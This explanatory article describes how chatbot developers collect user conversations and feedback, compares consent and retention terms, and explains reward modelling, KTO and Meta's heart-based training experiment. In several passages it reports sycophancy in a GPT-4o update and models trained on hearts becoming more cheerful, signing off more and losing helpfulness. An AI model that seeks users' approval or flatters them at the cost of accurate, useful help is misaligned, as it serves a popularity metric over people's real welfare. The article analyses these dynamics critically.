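# How user conversations and feedback shape what AI developers optimise

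## How a conversation can change the next model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI run on language models, programs that write text one small piece at a time. The company that trains a model (the developer) usually also runs the app people use it in, so it can use their responses to one model in building the next. People then respond to the new model, and their reactions help shape the one after that. Recommendation systems have long learned from clicks, views and likes in this way. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) credit those systems as the inspiration for training Meta's chatbot on its users' reactions.

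Developers generally say this loop is meant to make models more useful, but usefulness is hard to measure. A developer can measure whether someone liked an answer, how long they chatted and whether they came back, but a model that does better on these measures may not help people more. Whether it does depends largely on which measurements the developer acts on, and at what point in building the model.

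### One exchange, from log to training

Suppose a man who has slept badly for weeks asks a chatbot at one in the morning what to do. The chatbot suggests some habits and asks how he is feeling, and they talk for an hour. He gives one reply a thumbs-up and comes back the next night.

The developer now holds a log of the interaction, which includes more than the text of the conversation. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google collects prompts, uploaded files, generated answers, the model's intermediate "thinking" steps, any feedback, and records of how the user's apps and devices interacted with the service. The "usage data" category in OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* includes the features people use, the dates and times of access, and when they submit feedback on a response.

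OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training datasets before using them. Human reviewers at Google read some conversations, judge whether the answers were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which the company uses to improve later responses. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. OpenAI lets a limited number of staff and contractors read user content for several purposes, including improving its models (unless the user has opted out). It also sends selected portions to contractors to be annotated (labelled).

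After that, nobody outside the company can follow one man's question about sleep into a finished model. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure in aggregate. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must state whether they trained a model on data from user interactions, which services the data came from and whether it was text, images, audio or video. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI answered "yes" for its other services, naming ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and "no" for interactions with GPT-6 Astra itself, probably only because the model had no public users yet. OpenAI did not specify how it used the ChatGPT and Codex data in training, which matters because developers can use the same log in several quite different ways.

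### Post-training in plain steps

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pre-training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's early guesses are close to random. Training repeats the exercise across millions of sentences, each time slightly adjusting the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determines its output, until the model gives likely words the highest probabilities. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no consistent way of answering questions.

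Post-training supplies the manner. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company describes it in two stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning. The developer gathers good responses, written by people or by existing models, and trains the model to imitate them.
2. Reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model a prompt, lets it write responses, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

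Given the prompt "I can't sleep", a model might write one brief, practical answer and one warm, chatty answer. If the warm one scores higher, the model becomes a little more likely to write warmly. Over thousands of rounds, a slight preference in the scoring can give the model a warm, chatty personality. The procedure has no built-in check that high-scoring answers have the qualities the developer wanted.

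People can't read and score every answer in a run of that size, so developers collect a limited number of judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a judge would rate any new answer. The training score usually combines several signals. OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its Model Spec (its written account of how its models should behave) and whether users like them. It acknowledges that the relative weight of these signals shapes the model's behaviour. The influence of user feedback therefore depends both on whether a developer trains on it and on how much it counts against the other signals.

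### Who does the judging

Paid annotators judge answers by written guidelines. In the system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that it uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Annotators can take the time to check a claim, and guidelines can require them to mark down flattery, but they didn't ask the question and won't be affected by the answer.

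Ordinary users ask the question themselves and judge the answer without guidelines. Han and colleagues treat this as a reason to prefer users' feedback. They argue that annotators express preferences that researchers defined in advance, while the real aim is to serve the people who use the product. The argument is strong where the user is the authority, as on whether a birthday poem has the right tone. It is much weaker where the user can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In Meta's data, users tended not to react warmly when the chatbot refused a request, even when it was right to refuse, and a reward model trained on their heart reactions was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. The people who react are also a small part of the public. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, and the hearts clustered in areas such as emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations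 and personal writing. The Meta team eventually combined users' hearts with helpfulness and safety scores built on annotators' judgements.

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a heart, a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. (Han and colleagues call hearts "implicit", apparently because people leave them in the course of ordinary use.) Implicit feedback is behaviour that the developer treats as a judgement, such as carrying on with the chat, asking for a fresh answer or returning the next day. It is far more plentiful, since every user produces it and few give explicit feedback, but it is harder to interpret because someone who stops typing may have got what they needed or given up.

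Users' written replies are somewhat clearer feedback, but training on them does not always improve a model. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched two collections of real conversations for feedback in users' messages, such as requests for clarification. They then tested whether a model improved when training used the content of that feedback as well as whether it was positive or negative. The model improved on a benchmark of short questions that people had designed for testing, but not on one with longer and more complex questions.

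### Satisfaction, engagement, retention and welfare

All of these signals are proxies, measurable stand-ins for something the developer wants but cannot measure directly. People often confuse four things when they discuss what a proxy stands for. Satisfaction is the user's own judgement of how well an answer served them. Engagement is how many people use the product and how much. Retention is the share of users still active after a given time; Han and colleagues count a user as retained if they are active between eight and fourteen days after their first day. Welfare is how the person's life goes as a result, including effects they haven't noticed.

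The man who can't sleep shows how satisfaction, engagement, retention and welfare can diverge. If the chatbot chats pleasantly with him until two every night, he is satisfied, highly engaged and retained, but he sleeps worse than before. If it tells him in three lines to put the phone in another room and see a doctor if the problem lasts, he may be mildly annoyed and leave within two minutes, but he may sleep. He might then come back once a month with other questions because the advice worked. His retention would be high and his engagement very low, and his welfare would have improved.

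OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back to things that are useful. That inference is fair for someone who returns with a new spreadsheet but poor for someone who returns each night with the same unsolved problem, and a count of return visits can't distinguish between them.

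Ratings and engagement can also conflict. When Han and colleagues trained models to earn more hearts, the models asked roughly half as many follow-up questions and said "bye" more often (in 2.8% of responses at the strongest setting, up from 0.72% before). People tend to leave a heart as they sign off, so the training rewarded the models for signing off. Training on user approval therefore does not necessarily increase engagement, and each case needs to be examined separately.

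### Three routes from users to the next model

User data can influence the next model most directly by entering the reward. Meta's heart-based reward model is one example. Another is the signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that OpenAI added when it trained an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Every round of training pushes the model towards whatever the users' signal favours.

Developers can also use user data to choose which model to release. They often compare several candidate versions in an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions and measures what they do. Because the assignment is random, a difference in behaviour too large to be chance must come from the versions themselves. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users before a launch, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage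 patterns.

A test that counts hearts needs many prompts because hearts are rare. In Meta's test, each version answered at least a million prompts. At one heart per thousand messages, each version would get about 1,000 hearts, and two identical models could easily differ by nearly 90 by chance. A new version would therefore need to earn around 9% more hearts for the test to detect a difference. Time spent and return visits can be measured without anyone pressing a button, which presumably adds to their appeal.

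Choosing among candidate models is a form of optimisation, even if no chats are used for training. Imagine a developer that trains ten candidates entirely on the judgements of paid annotators, tests each on the public and ships the one with the most return visits. If the candidates' effects on return visits follow a bell curve and the test measures them accurately, the winner's effect will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the typical candidate's. If the developer then builds the next ten from that winner and repeats the process, the models drift towards whatever brings people back. This selection has a weaker effect than a reward, because a test can only pick from the variety that training happens to produce, while a reward acts thousands of times within a single training run. But developers release updates often. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in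 its first year, each combining many smaller adjustments that the company had tested separately.

Han and colleagues propose a way to screen candidate models without needing a live test. Developers would run each candidate's answers through the heart-based reward model and hold back any version whose predicted score falls, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

The last route is through the company's targets, and it is the hardest to see from outside. Managers use statistics on millions of users to track what is growing, and they turn some of those statistics into goals. The goals then influence which problems staff work on, which candidate models they build and which result counts as a win in an A/B test. The goals can also affect the reward used in training. Meta's researchers chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because, of the signals they compared, hearts had the strongest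 positive correlation with retention. Retention therefore influenced what they trained the model on, although they did not train it on retention itself. They note that such long-term outcomes are much harder for a reward model to predict.

### Four uses of the same log

"Using chats for training" can mean several things, and a product's consent settings may cover some and leave out others.

| Use | What the developer takes from the sleepless man's log | What it can change |
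|---|---|---|
| Training text | The conversation, as material to learn from or imitate | What the model knows and how it writes |
| Prompt | His question alone, to which a model writes new answers | Which situations the model practises or faces in testing |
| Reward label | The thumbs-up on one reply | Which kinds of answer score well |
| Product statistic | An hour of use and a return the next night | Which model the developer releases and what its teams aim for |

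Developers rarely separate these uses when they write for the public. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT improves through further training on their conversations unless they opt out, which could describe any of the first three rows. Prompts get the least attention, though developers clearly use them. Meta drew on requests from its live product when it trained for hearts, and OpenAI included challenging requests from real use in its safety testing of GPT-6 Astra. Developers can also use one log for several purposes. OpenAI tells business customers who choose to share data that it will use the data to identify usage patterns, measure model quality and inform later evaluation and training. The distinction between statistics and labels can also be unclear. QuillBot, which makes a writing assistant, says it uses data on feature usage and quality signals to teach its AI which outputs users like most.

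Opting out of training often doesn't cover conversations that a user rates. The help-centre version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if someone who has opted out still presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar arrangement for Claude. When a user presses either button, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, separated from the user's ID, and may use the feedback to study user behaviour as well as to train models.

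The training setting has even less bearing on product statistics. OpenAI's opt-out in Europe covers "Content", meaning the prompts, files and other material people put in. Usage data are a separate category, and the company lists analysing how people use its services as part of providing them. Under that wording, opting out of training would not stop the man's second visit being counted in an A/B test. On a related point, Google says explicitly that Gemini's settings do not control whether it processes chats into anonymised data for improving its services. It also keeps information about how often someone uses Gemini until that person deletes their Google account.

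## What developers collect and what users agree to

By default, anyone who uses ChatGPT or Gemini with a personal account agrees to let the developer train on their conversations. They can opt out only by finding and changing a setting. Under an opt-in system, the developer can't train on a conversation until the user agrees. The default largely determines whose conversations a developer can use to train its next model.

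### Six developers' terms compared

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the terms that six American developers set for their consumer chatbots: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these companies hold nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The Stanford team started with each company's main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025 and followed its links. Because some policies contained too little about the chatbot, the researchers also opened a new account with each service and gathered the documents linked from the sign-up screens and settings. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, using categories mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's coding.

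The researchers concluded that all six developers appeared to train on users' chats by default, and that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. The researchers had to read six documents to establish OpenAI's practices alone, and nearly every company's secondary pages described practices that its main policy left out.

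The conclusion about Amazon is weaker than the rest because Amazon's privacy policy did not mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice in its chatbot, Nova, which told users that Amazon might review and retain their interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". The paper is also inconsistent in places. According to its text, Amazon accepts users from the age of 13, but according to its summary table, it does not. The text reports no clear way to opt out of Google's training, but the table lists one. These inconsistencies don't undermine the main result, because most of the developers confirm it on their own help pages.

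### The terms by developer

Developers often change what they tell users about training data. In December 2025, Microsoft told users of its Copilot chatbot that it did not train on files they uploaded, whatever their privacy settings. By August 2026, it listed uploaded images and files among the material it trains on, after taking steps to remove identifying details.

The table therefore gives a date for each developer. All columns except the last cover personal accounts. OpenAI's row draws mainly on its *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's on its *How long do you store my data?* and its announcement of new terms in 2025, and Google's on its privacy pages for Gemini. The row for Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, comes from answers published for consumers by xAI (2025), which has since become SpaceXAI. Amazon's row and most of Meta's come from King and colleagues, who also supply several of the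 entries on minors. The Amazon and Meta rows are the oldest and least certain.

| Developer and date | Trains by default? | How to refuse | How long it keeps chats | Human review | Under-18s | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Aug–Dec 2026 | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Yes; opting out ends review for model improvement only | Accepts teenagers; a parent may control the setting on a linked account | Exempt unless they opt in |
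| Anthropic, Aug 2025–July 2026 | Users must choose; the 2025 pop-up had the switch set to "On" | Turn off model improvement in privacy settings | Up to 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off | Yes, by a small number of staff | Does not accept them | Exempt unless they opt in or send feedback |
| Google, Oct 2026 | Yes | Turn off "Keep activity" | 18 months, or 72 hours with the setting off; reviewed chats up to 3 years | Yes; safety review continues after refusal | Trains on 13–18s only if they opt in (2025) | Separate terms may apply |
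| Microsoft, Aug 2026 | Yes, for signed-in adults in most countries | Turn off model training in settings | 18 months | Yes; no way to opt out | Does not train on signed-in under-18s | Exempt |
| Meta, 2025 | Yes | Objection form; no clear switch | No fixed limit | Yes | Accepts teenagers; no separate treatment stated | Not stated |
| Amazon, May 2025 | Apparently | Not stated | Indefinitely | Notice says interactions "may be reviewed" | Study contradicts itself | Not stated |
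| xAI, May 2025 | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model" | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Yes, by a limited number of staff | 13–17s need a parent's permission | Exempt |

Users lose more by refusing training in some products than in others. A ChatGPT user can turn training off and keep their chat history. In Gemini, one setting controls both, so a person who refuses training also stops saving new chats to their activity. Google also disables some features while the setting is off, including the link to Google Workspace (its email and documents) and tasks that Gemini carries out in a remote browser. Someone who wants Gemini to search their email therefore has a reason to leave training on, even if they would prefer to refuse it. They can still keep a single conversation out of training by using a temporary chat.

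The rules for people who use a chatbot without signing in differ considerably between developers. Microsoft doesn't train on their conversations. OpenAI lets them turn training off, but saves the choice only in the browser where they made it. In some regions outside the EU and the UK, xAI gives them no way to opt out of training.

A single opt-out rarely covers everything a developer collects. OpenAI has separate controls for voice conversations and for the extra context that Codex takes from a user's working environment. It also makes an exception for its "Trusted Access" programmes, which support more sensitive work. During sessions in one of these, Daybreak, OpenAI may train on content from a personal account even if the user has opted out, and it says this helps guard against cyber misuse. Anthropic makes an exception for conversations flagged for safety review, which it may use to train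 the models its safeguards team relies on. Both exceptions have a plausible safety purpose, but a user who has turned off the main setting could easily miss them.

Meta offers the least direct control. In *Privacy Matters* (2023), it told users that they could delete what they had shared with its chatbot by typing "/reset-ai". By 2025 it had a form for objecting to training on one's public posts and interactions with its AI features. The fact-checking outlet PolitiFact reported in November 2025 that Meta does not train its AI on private messages in Instagram, WhatsApp or Messenger, though it does collect public photos, posts and comments. King and colleagues found that Meta treats conversations with its chatbot as training material by default, though they may look like private messages to the people typing them.

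### Keeping and reading the conversations

The longer a developer keeps a chat, the more models it can use that chat to train. In 2025, Anthropic changed its terms to extend retention from 30 days to five years for users who allow training. A conversation from December 2026 could in principle contribute to every Claude model that Anthropic trains until December 2031.

Opting out or deleting chats later has limited effect. OpenAI says it will not train on a user's new conversations after they opt out, which leaves it unclear whether it can still train on old ones. Anthropic also excludes earlier chats from future training, but it can't remove them from models it has already trained, and it leaves them in training runs that are under way. Deleting a chat has much the same effect. If Google's human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it.

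Most of the seven developers let people read some conversations, both to improve models and to investigate abuse. Refusing training does not prevent all human review, as Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* points out. Microsoft says users can't opt out of human review. Companies often separate the text from the user's account before review, but a person who describes their job, their town and their illness may be recognisable without a name. King and colleagues cite a Business Insider investigation in which contract workers for Meta said they routinely saw information that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from the chat data the workers shared.

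### When a rating overrides a refusal

OpenAI and Anthropic apply the exception for ratings only to the conversation that the user rated, but Google applies it more widely. When a user who has turned off "Keep activity" sends feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including any uploaded files and data from connected apps. A complaint about a wrong train time could therefore also give Google a question the user asked about a blood test that morning. Human reviewers may read the material, and Google may use it to develop its machine-learning technologies.

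Grok's rules on feedback differ between the social network X and the separate Grok app. Grok is built into X, where it has its own training setting. X warns users who have opted out that X and xAI may still train on a conversation if the user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For the Grok app, xAI says only that it may use "that feedback" for training, without specifying whether that includes the conversation.

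The other three developers' policies on training with feedback are unclear. Microsoft says it does not train on data from people who have opted out, but does not say whether this includes their ratings. King and colleagues found no clear statement in Meta's or Amazon's policies on whether those companies train on user feedback.

The exception can also apply to business customers. Anthropic does not train on their chats by default, but it may train on a conversation if the user presses either thumbs button. An employee could therefore make a conversation available for training that the employer assumed was exempt.

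Developers have a reasonable case for collecting some of this data. A report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice is hard to act on without the surrounding conversation, and Google gives safety as an example of how it uses the data. But the same conversation is well suited to training a reward model, since it contains a prompt, an answer and the user's judgement of it. A person who opts out but keeps rating answers withholds most of their chats as training text but still supplies reward labels. The terms don't distinguish between learning from a rating to prevent harm and learning from it to make answers more popular.

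### How developers put the question

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. It announced the change that August in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) and presented it as giving users a choice. New users would choose when they signed up. Existing users would see a pop-up and had until 8 October to decide. After that date, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude.

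According to a news report carried by TechYes, Anthropic's pop-up had a heading about updated terms in large letters and a big black "Accept" button at the bottom. A line in smaller print between them allowed Anthropic to train on the user's chats and coding sessions, and the switch beside it was already set to "On". A user who pressed "Accept" without turning the switch off agreed to training and to five years of storage.

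Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classified this as a move from opt-in to opt-out, which seems right. Anthropic did email existing users about the change and ask each of them to choose, which is more than leaving the setting buried in a menu. But the switch in the pop-up was already on, so Anthropic can't tell users who agreed from those who didn't notice. A pop-up with no preset answer would have shown what people wanted.

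The wording of the settings may also influence what people choose. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone", and xAI's label is nearly the same. King and colleagues argue that OpenAI's phrase appeals to users' guilt by presenting the company's interest as the public's. Jennifer King, the study's lead author, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot’s Privacy Settings*, that such labels suggest people will make the product worse if they refuse. This is plausible, but neither the study nor the interview includes a test of whether a plainer label would lead more people to refuse. The default probably matters more, since people rarely change settings whose effects they can't see.

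The help pages that explain these settings don't report how many people refuse. Even a high refusal rate would leave the largest developers with plenty of data. ChatGPT had 700 million users by August 2025, so if half of them had opted out, OpenAI would still have had permission to train on the conversations of 350 million people. Refusals could, however, change what kinds of conversations the data contains. People who look for a privacy setting may use chatbots differently from those who never open the menu, and a model trained only on the second group's conversations will learn that group's habits and tastes.

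A few uses of data are still opt-in. Google uses audio recordings, videos and shared screens from Gemini's live mode to improve its services only if the user turns that on, although it uses the written transcripts if "Keep activity" is on. Members of Anthropic's Trusted Tester Program explicitly agree to training. OpenAI lets business customers who build on its models choose to share their data, and they can turn sharing off later.

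### Whose conversations are left

Business customers mostly get the opposite default from consumers. OpenAI exempts its products for companies, schools and healthcare organisations, as well as its API, which other firms use to build on its models. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI have similar exemptions. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system, in which organisations get by default a protection that ordinary users must seek out. Paying for a personal subscription does not change this. Tom's Guide notes that ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro remain under consumer terms.

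Leaving out most workplace accounts probably affects what the models learn as well as who has privacy. The conversations a developer can train on will lean towards what people do on personal accounts, such as asking for advice, talking about relationships and writing for fun. They will still include some work, since many people use personal accounts for their jobs and both OpenAI and Anthropic include coding sessions from consumer plans. But the training pool includes ratings from personal chats by default and excludes most ratings from workplaces, such as a bank's legal department.

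Policies on minors vary more. Anthropic does not allow users under 18, although King and colleagues note that it did not verify ages at sign-up. Microsoft accepts teenagers and says it does not train on their chats when they are signed in. According to the 2025 study, Google trained on chats from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. OpenAI lets parents manage the training setting on a teenager's account, but only if they have linked it. xAI requires a parent's permission for users aged 13 to 17 and tells parents to choose suitable data controls, but does not mention a different training default for that age group.

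King and colleagues report that four of the six companies they studied appear to train on children's chats. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, the researchers assumed this because the companies' policies did not mention treating teenagers' chats differently.

### Permission, practice and purpose

Policies describe what a developer may do, and companies have good reason to write them broadly. A company might have permission to train on every chat but use only a small sample, or keep that permission for future use. King and colleagues conclude that, despite all the "mays" in the policies, companies are training on chats unless the companies explicitly deny it, but a policy alone can't support that conclusion.

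OpenAI confirms in its public summary for GPT-6 Astra that it used ChatGPT and Codex data to train the model, but doesn't explain how. King told ABC News (*AI chatbots and privacy*, 2026) that outsiders also don't really know what companies remove from such data before training on it.

A company may also collect more than its users realise. In July 2026 a security researcher found that Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding assistant, was uploading customers' entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage. In one test it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes, about 26,000 times the 192 kilobytes the task needed, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The uploads appeared to stop soon after the researcher published the findings, and Musk promised to delete everything, but customers had no obvious way to check that he had. No one reading SpaceXAI's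 consumer terms could have predicted the uploads, though nothing in the Axios report indicates that the company trained on the code.

Axios also reported that Anthropic began keeping user data for 30 days when it released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, although several business customers had agreements that it would keep none. Anthropic said the change was for safety work.

Developers give mostly broad purposes for using this data. OpenAI says that training on users' content makes its models more accurate and better at solving people's specific problems. Anthropic mentions better coding, analysis and reasoning, and better detection of harmful content. Microsoft says that varied conversations help its models understand regional languages and trending topics. Google cites safety and accuracy, and separately lists producing statistics on how people use Gemini to better tailor the experience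 to them.

xAI and X come closest to naming engagement as a purpose in their pages about Grok. xAI says that users' data help it provide "more accurate, relevant, and engaging responses". X uses almost the same phrase, and adds that the data help develop Grok's sense of humour so that people enjoy talking to it more. This is only slight evidence that xAI optimises for engagement, because "engaging" can simply mean lively, and a word on a help page doesn't show that the company rewards its models for keeping people talking. Other companies could be doing so even though their stated purposes don't include the word.

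Developers also have reason to want conversations as new training data, regardless of engagement. They have already used most of the text on the internet, and King told Kantrowitz that fresh human conversation is very valuable because models that train repeatedly on AI-written text deteriorate. A company could collect every chat it can for that reason alone. It could also use the same chats to train a model to be correct, to win thumbs-ups or to bring people back the next day, and describe any of these to users as improving the service.

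## Turning reactions and behaviour into a reward

To train a model on users' reactions, a developer has to turn each reaction into a number. A choice between two answers, a heart, an irritated reply and an accepted line of code all need different methods, and each method makes assumptions about what the user meant. If those assumptions are wrong, the errors end up in the model's behaviour.

### Scoring pairs and single reactions

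Chatbots sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better. Developers usually turn these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$. The chance that someone prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ then depends only on the gap between their scores. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, write it as:

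$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With equal scores the chance is 50%. With a gap of one point it is 73%, and with a gap of two it is 88%. Nobody can observe the hidden scores, so the developer trains a reward model to estimate them by minimising this loss over all the recorded choices, where $y_w$ is the answer the user chose:

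$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would leave it unchanged. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

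Most reactions aren't comparisons, because the user saw only one answer. For a yes/no signal such as a heart, the reward model instead estimates the probability $p$ that the answer will receive one. The developer trains it with the cross-entropy loss, where $s$ is 1 if the user reacted and 0 if not:

$$L = -\big[s\log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\big]$$

A reaction to a single reply is harder to learn from than a comparison between two. When one person compares two answers to the same question, the topic and the person's mood are the same for both, so the choice mostly reflects the answers. A heart on a single reply may reflect the topic or the person's mood as much as the reply. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired judgements from Anthropic, discarded one answer from each pair at random and labelled the remaining answers good or bad. A reward model trained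 on these labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as they added data. But annotators had judged every answer in that set, whereas in a live product most answers have no label, and whether they get one depends on who reads them.

### Training against the score

The developer then trains the chatbot to score highly without moving too far from the model it started as. With several rewards, the usual objective is to maximise:

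$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The rewards $r_k$ might be helpfulness, safety and user approval, and the weights $w_k$ set how much each one counts. The last term, the KL divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalised. Without this penalty, training can push the model towards strange or ungrammatical text that the reward model overrates.

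The model that best meets this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the total weighted reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the starting chatbot is equally likely to give the man who can't sleep a brief reply or a warm one, and the warm one scores one point higher. If $\beta$ is 1, the trained chatbot will be warm 73% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.25, it will be warm 98% of the time. The same slight preference among users can therefore produce a mild tendency or an almost fixed habit, depending on the $\beta$ the developer chooses.

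### KTO and unpaired thumbs

A developer can also skip the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on pairs of answers. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), developed by Ethayarajh and colleagues, needs only individual answers labelled "good" or "bad", so it can learn from one user's thumbs-up and another user's thumbs-down. Its name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and usually feel losses more strongly.

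KTO defines an answer's implied reward as how much likelier the model in training is to write it than the starting model:

$$r = \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the two models. The value of an answer is then:

$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{for a thumbs-up}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{for a thumbs-down}\end{cases}$$

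Training minimises the average of $\lambda - v$, using the $\lambda$ that matches each answer's label. This makes liked answers more likely and disliked answers less likely. If training made all cheerful text more likely, the reference point $z_0$ would rise too and cancel much of the gain, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the liked answers from the rest.

The two $\lambda$ settings let a developer correct for uneven numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. In one test, the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and gave each remaining one about 13 times the weight of a bad one. The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way still beat one trained with DPO on the complete pairs. KTO matched or outperformed DPO across models of 1 to 30 billion parameters.

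KTO also tolerates some noise in the feedback. Because $\sigma$ flattens at both ends, an example that strongly contradicts the current model has almost no effect on training. This helps when someone presses the wrong button, but the model may also fail to learn from examples that are correct but hard. The researchers prove that when people disagree about the same two answers, KTO (with equal $\lambda$ settings) moves the model towards the majority's choice, whereas DPO can favour the minority's. In a chatbot, that majority would include only people who press a feedback button.

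### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues give an unusually full account of putting users' reactions into the reward of a live chatbot. They first examined whether the shares of messages with a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down on people's first day with Meta AI were associated with still being active in the second week, controlling for the number of prompts they sent and images they generated. When the share with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower.

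These effects are small. An odds ratio of 1.08 raises a 20% chance of staying to about 21%, and a ten-point difference is enormous when the average message has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a heart. The result is also only a correlation. People who already like the app may both leave hearts and come back, in which case persuading others to leave hearts would not make them return. Retention was one of three criteria for choosing a signal, along with having enough data and a clearly positive meaning, and the researchers admit that the choice often begins with "vibes".

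They then trained the reward model, which they call P[Love], on a million examples. It is a small Llama 3 model that reads up to ten turns of conversation and estimates the chance that the latest answer will get a heart. It scored an answer that had received a heart above one that hadn't 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had measured in live tests. However, it was poor at recognising facts. The team tried to filter out data in which users had withheld hearts from proper refusals, but this barely helped, so they kept the data and relied on a separate safety reward.

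Finally, they trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three, while P[Love] had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At each step the model wrote four answers to a prompt and learned from the one that scored best, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Each reward had its own set of prompts.

| Version | Weight on P[Love] | Change in hearts in the live test | Average helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
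|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version's gain is well above zero, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 37%. The moderate version's interval runs from under 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because Meta randomly assigned users to versions but treated each prompt as independent. One user may send dozens of prompts.

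The researchers describe the loss in helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary, but the formula can convert the gaps between scores into preference rates. The aggressive version's gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version. That is a fairly mild loss, but it is spread over ordinary requests, while the 28% gain amounts to 28 extra hearts in every 100,000 messages. Whether the gain justified the loss depends on how well those few hearts represent the opinions of everyone who didn't leave one.

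Training for hearts mainly changed the chatbot's tone. The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

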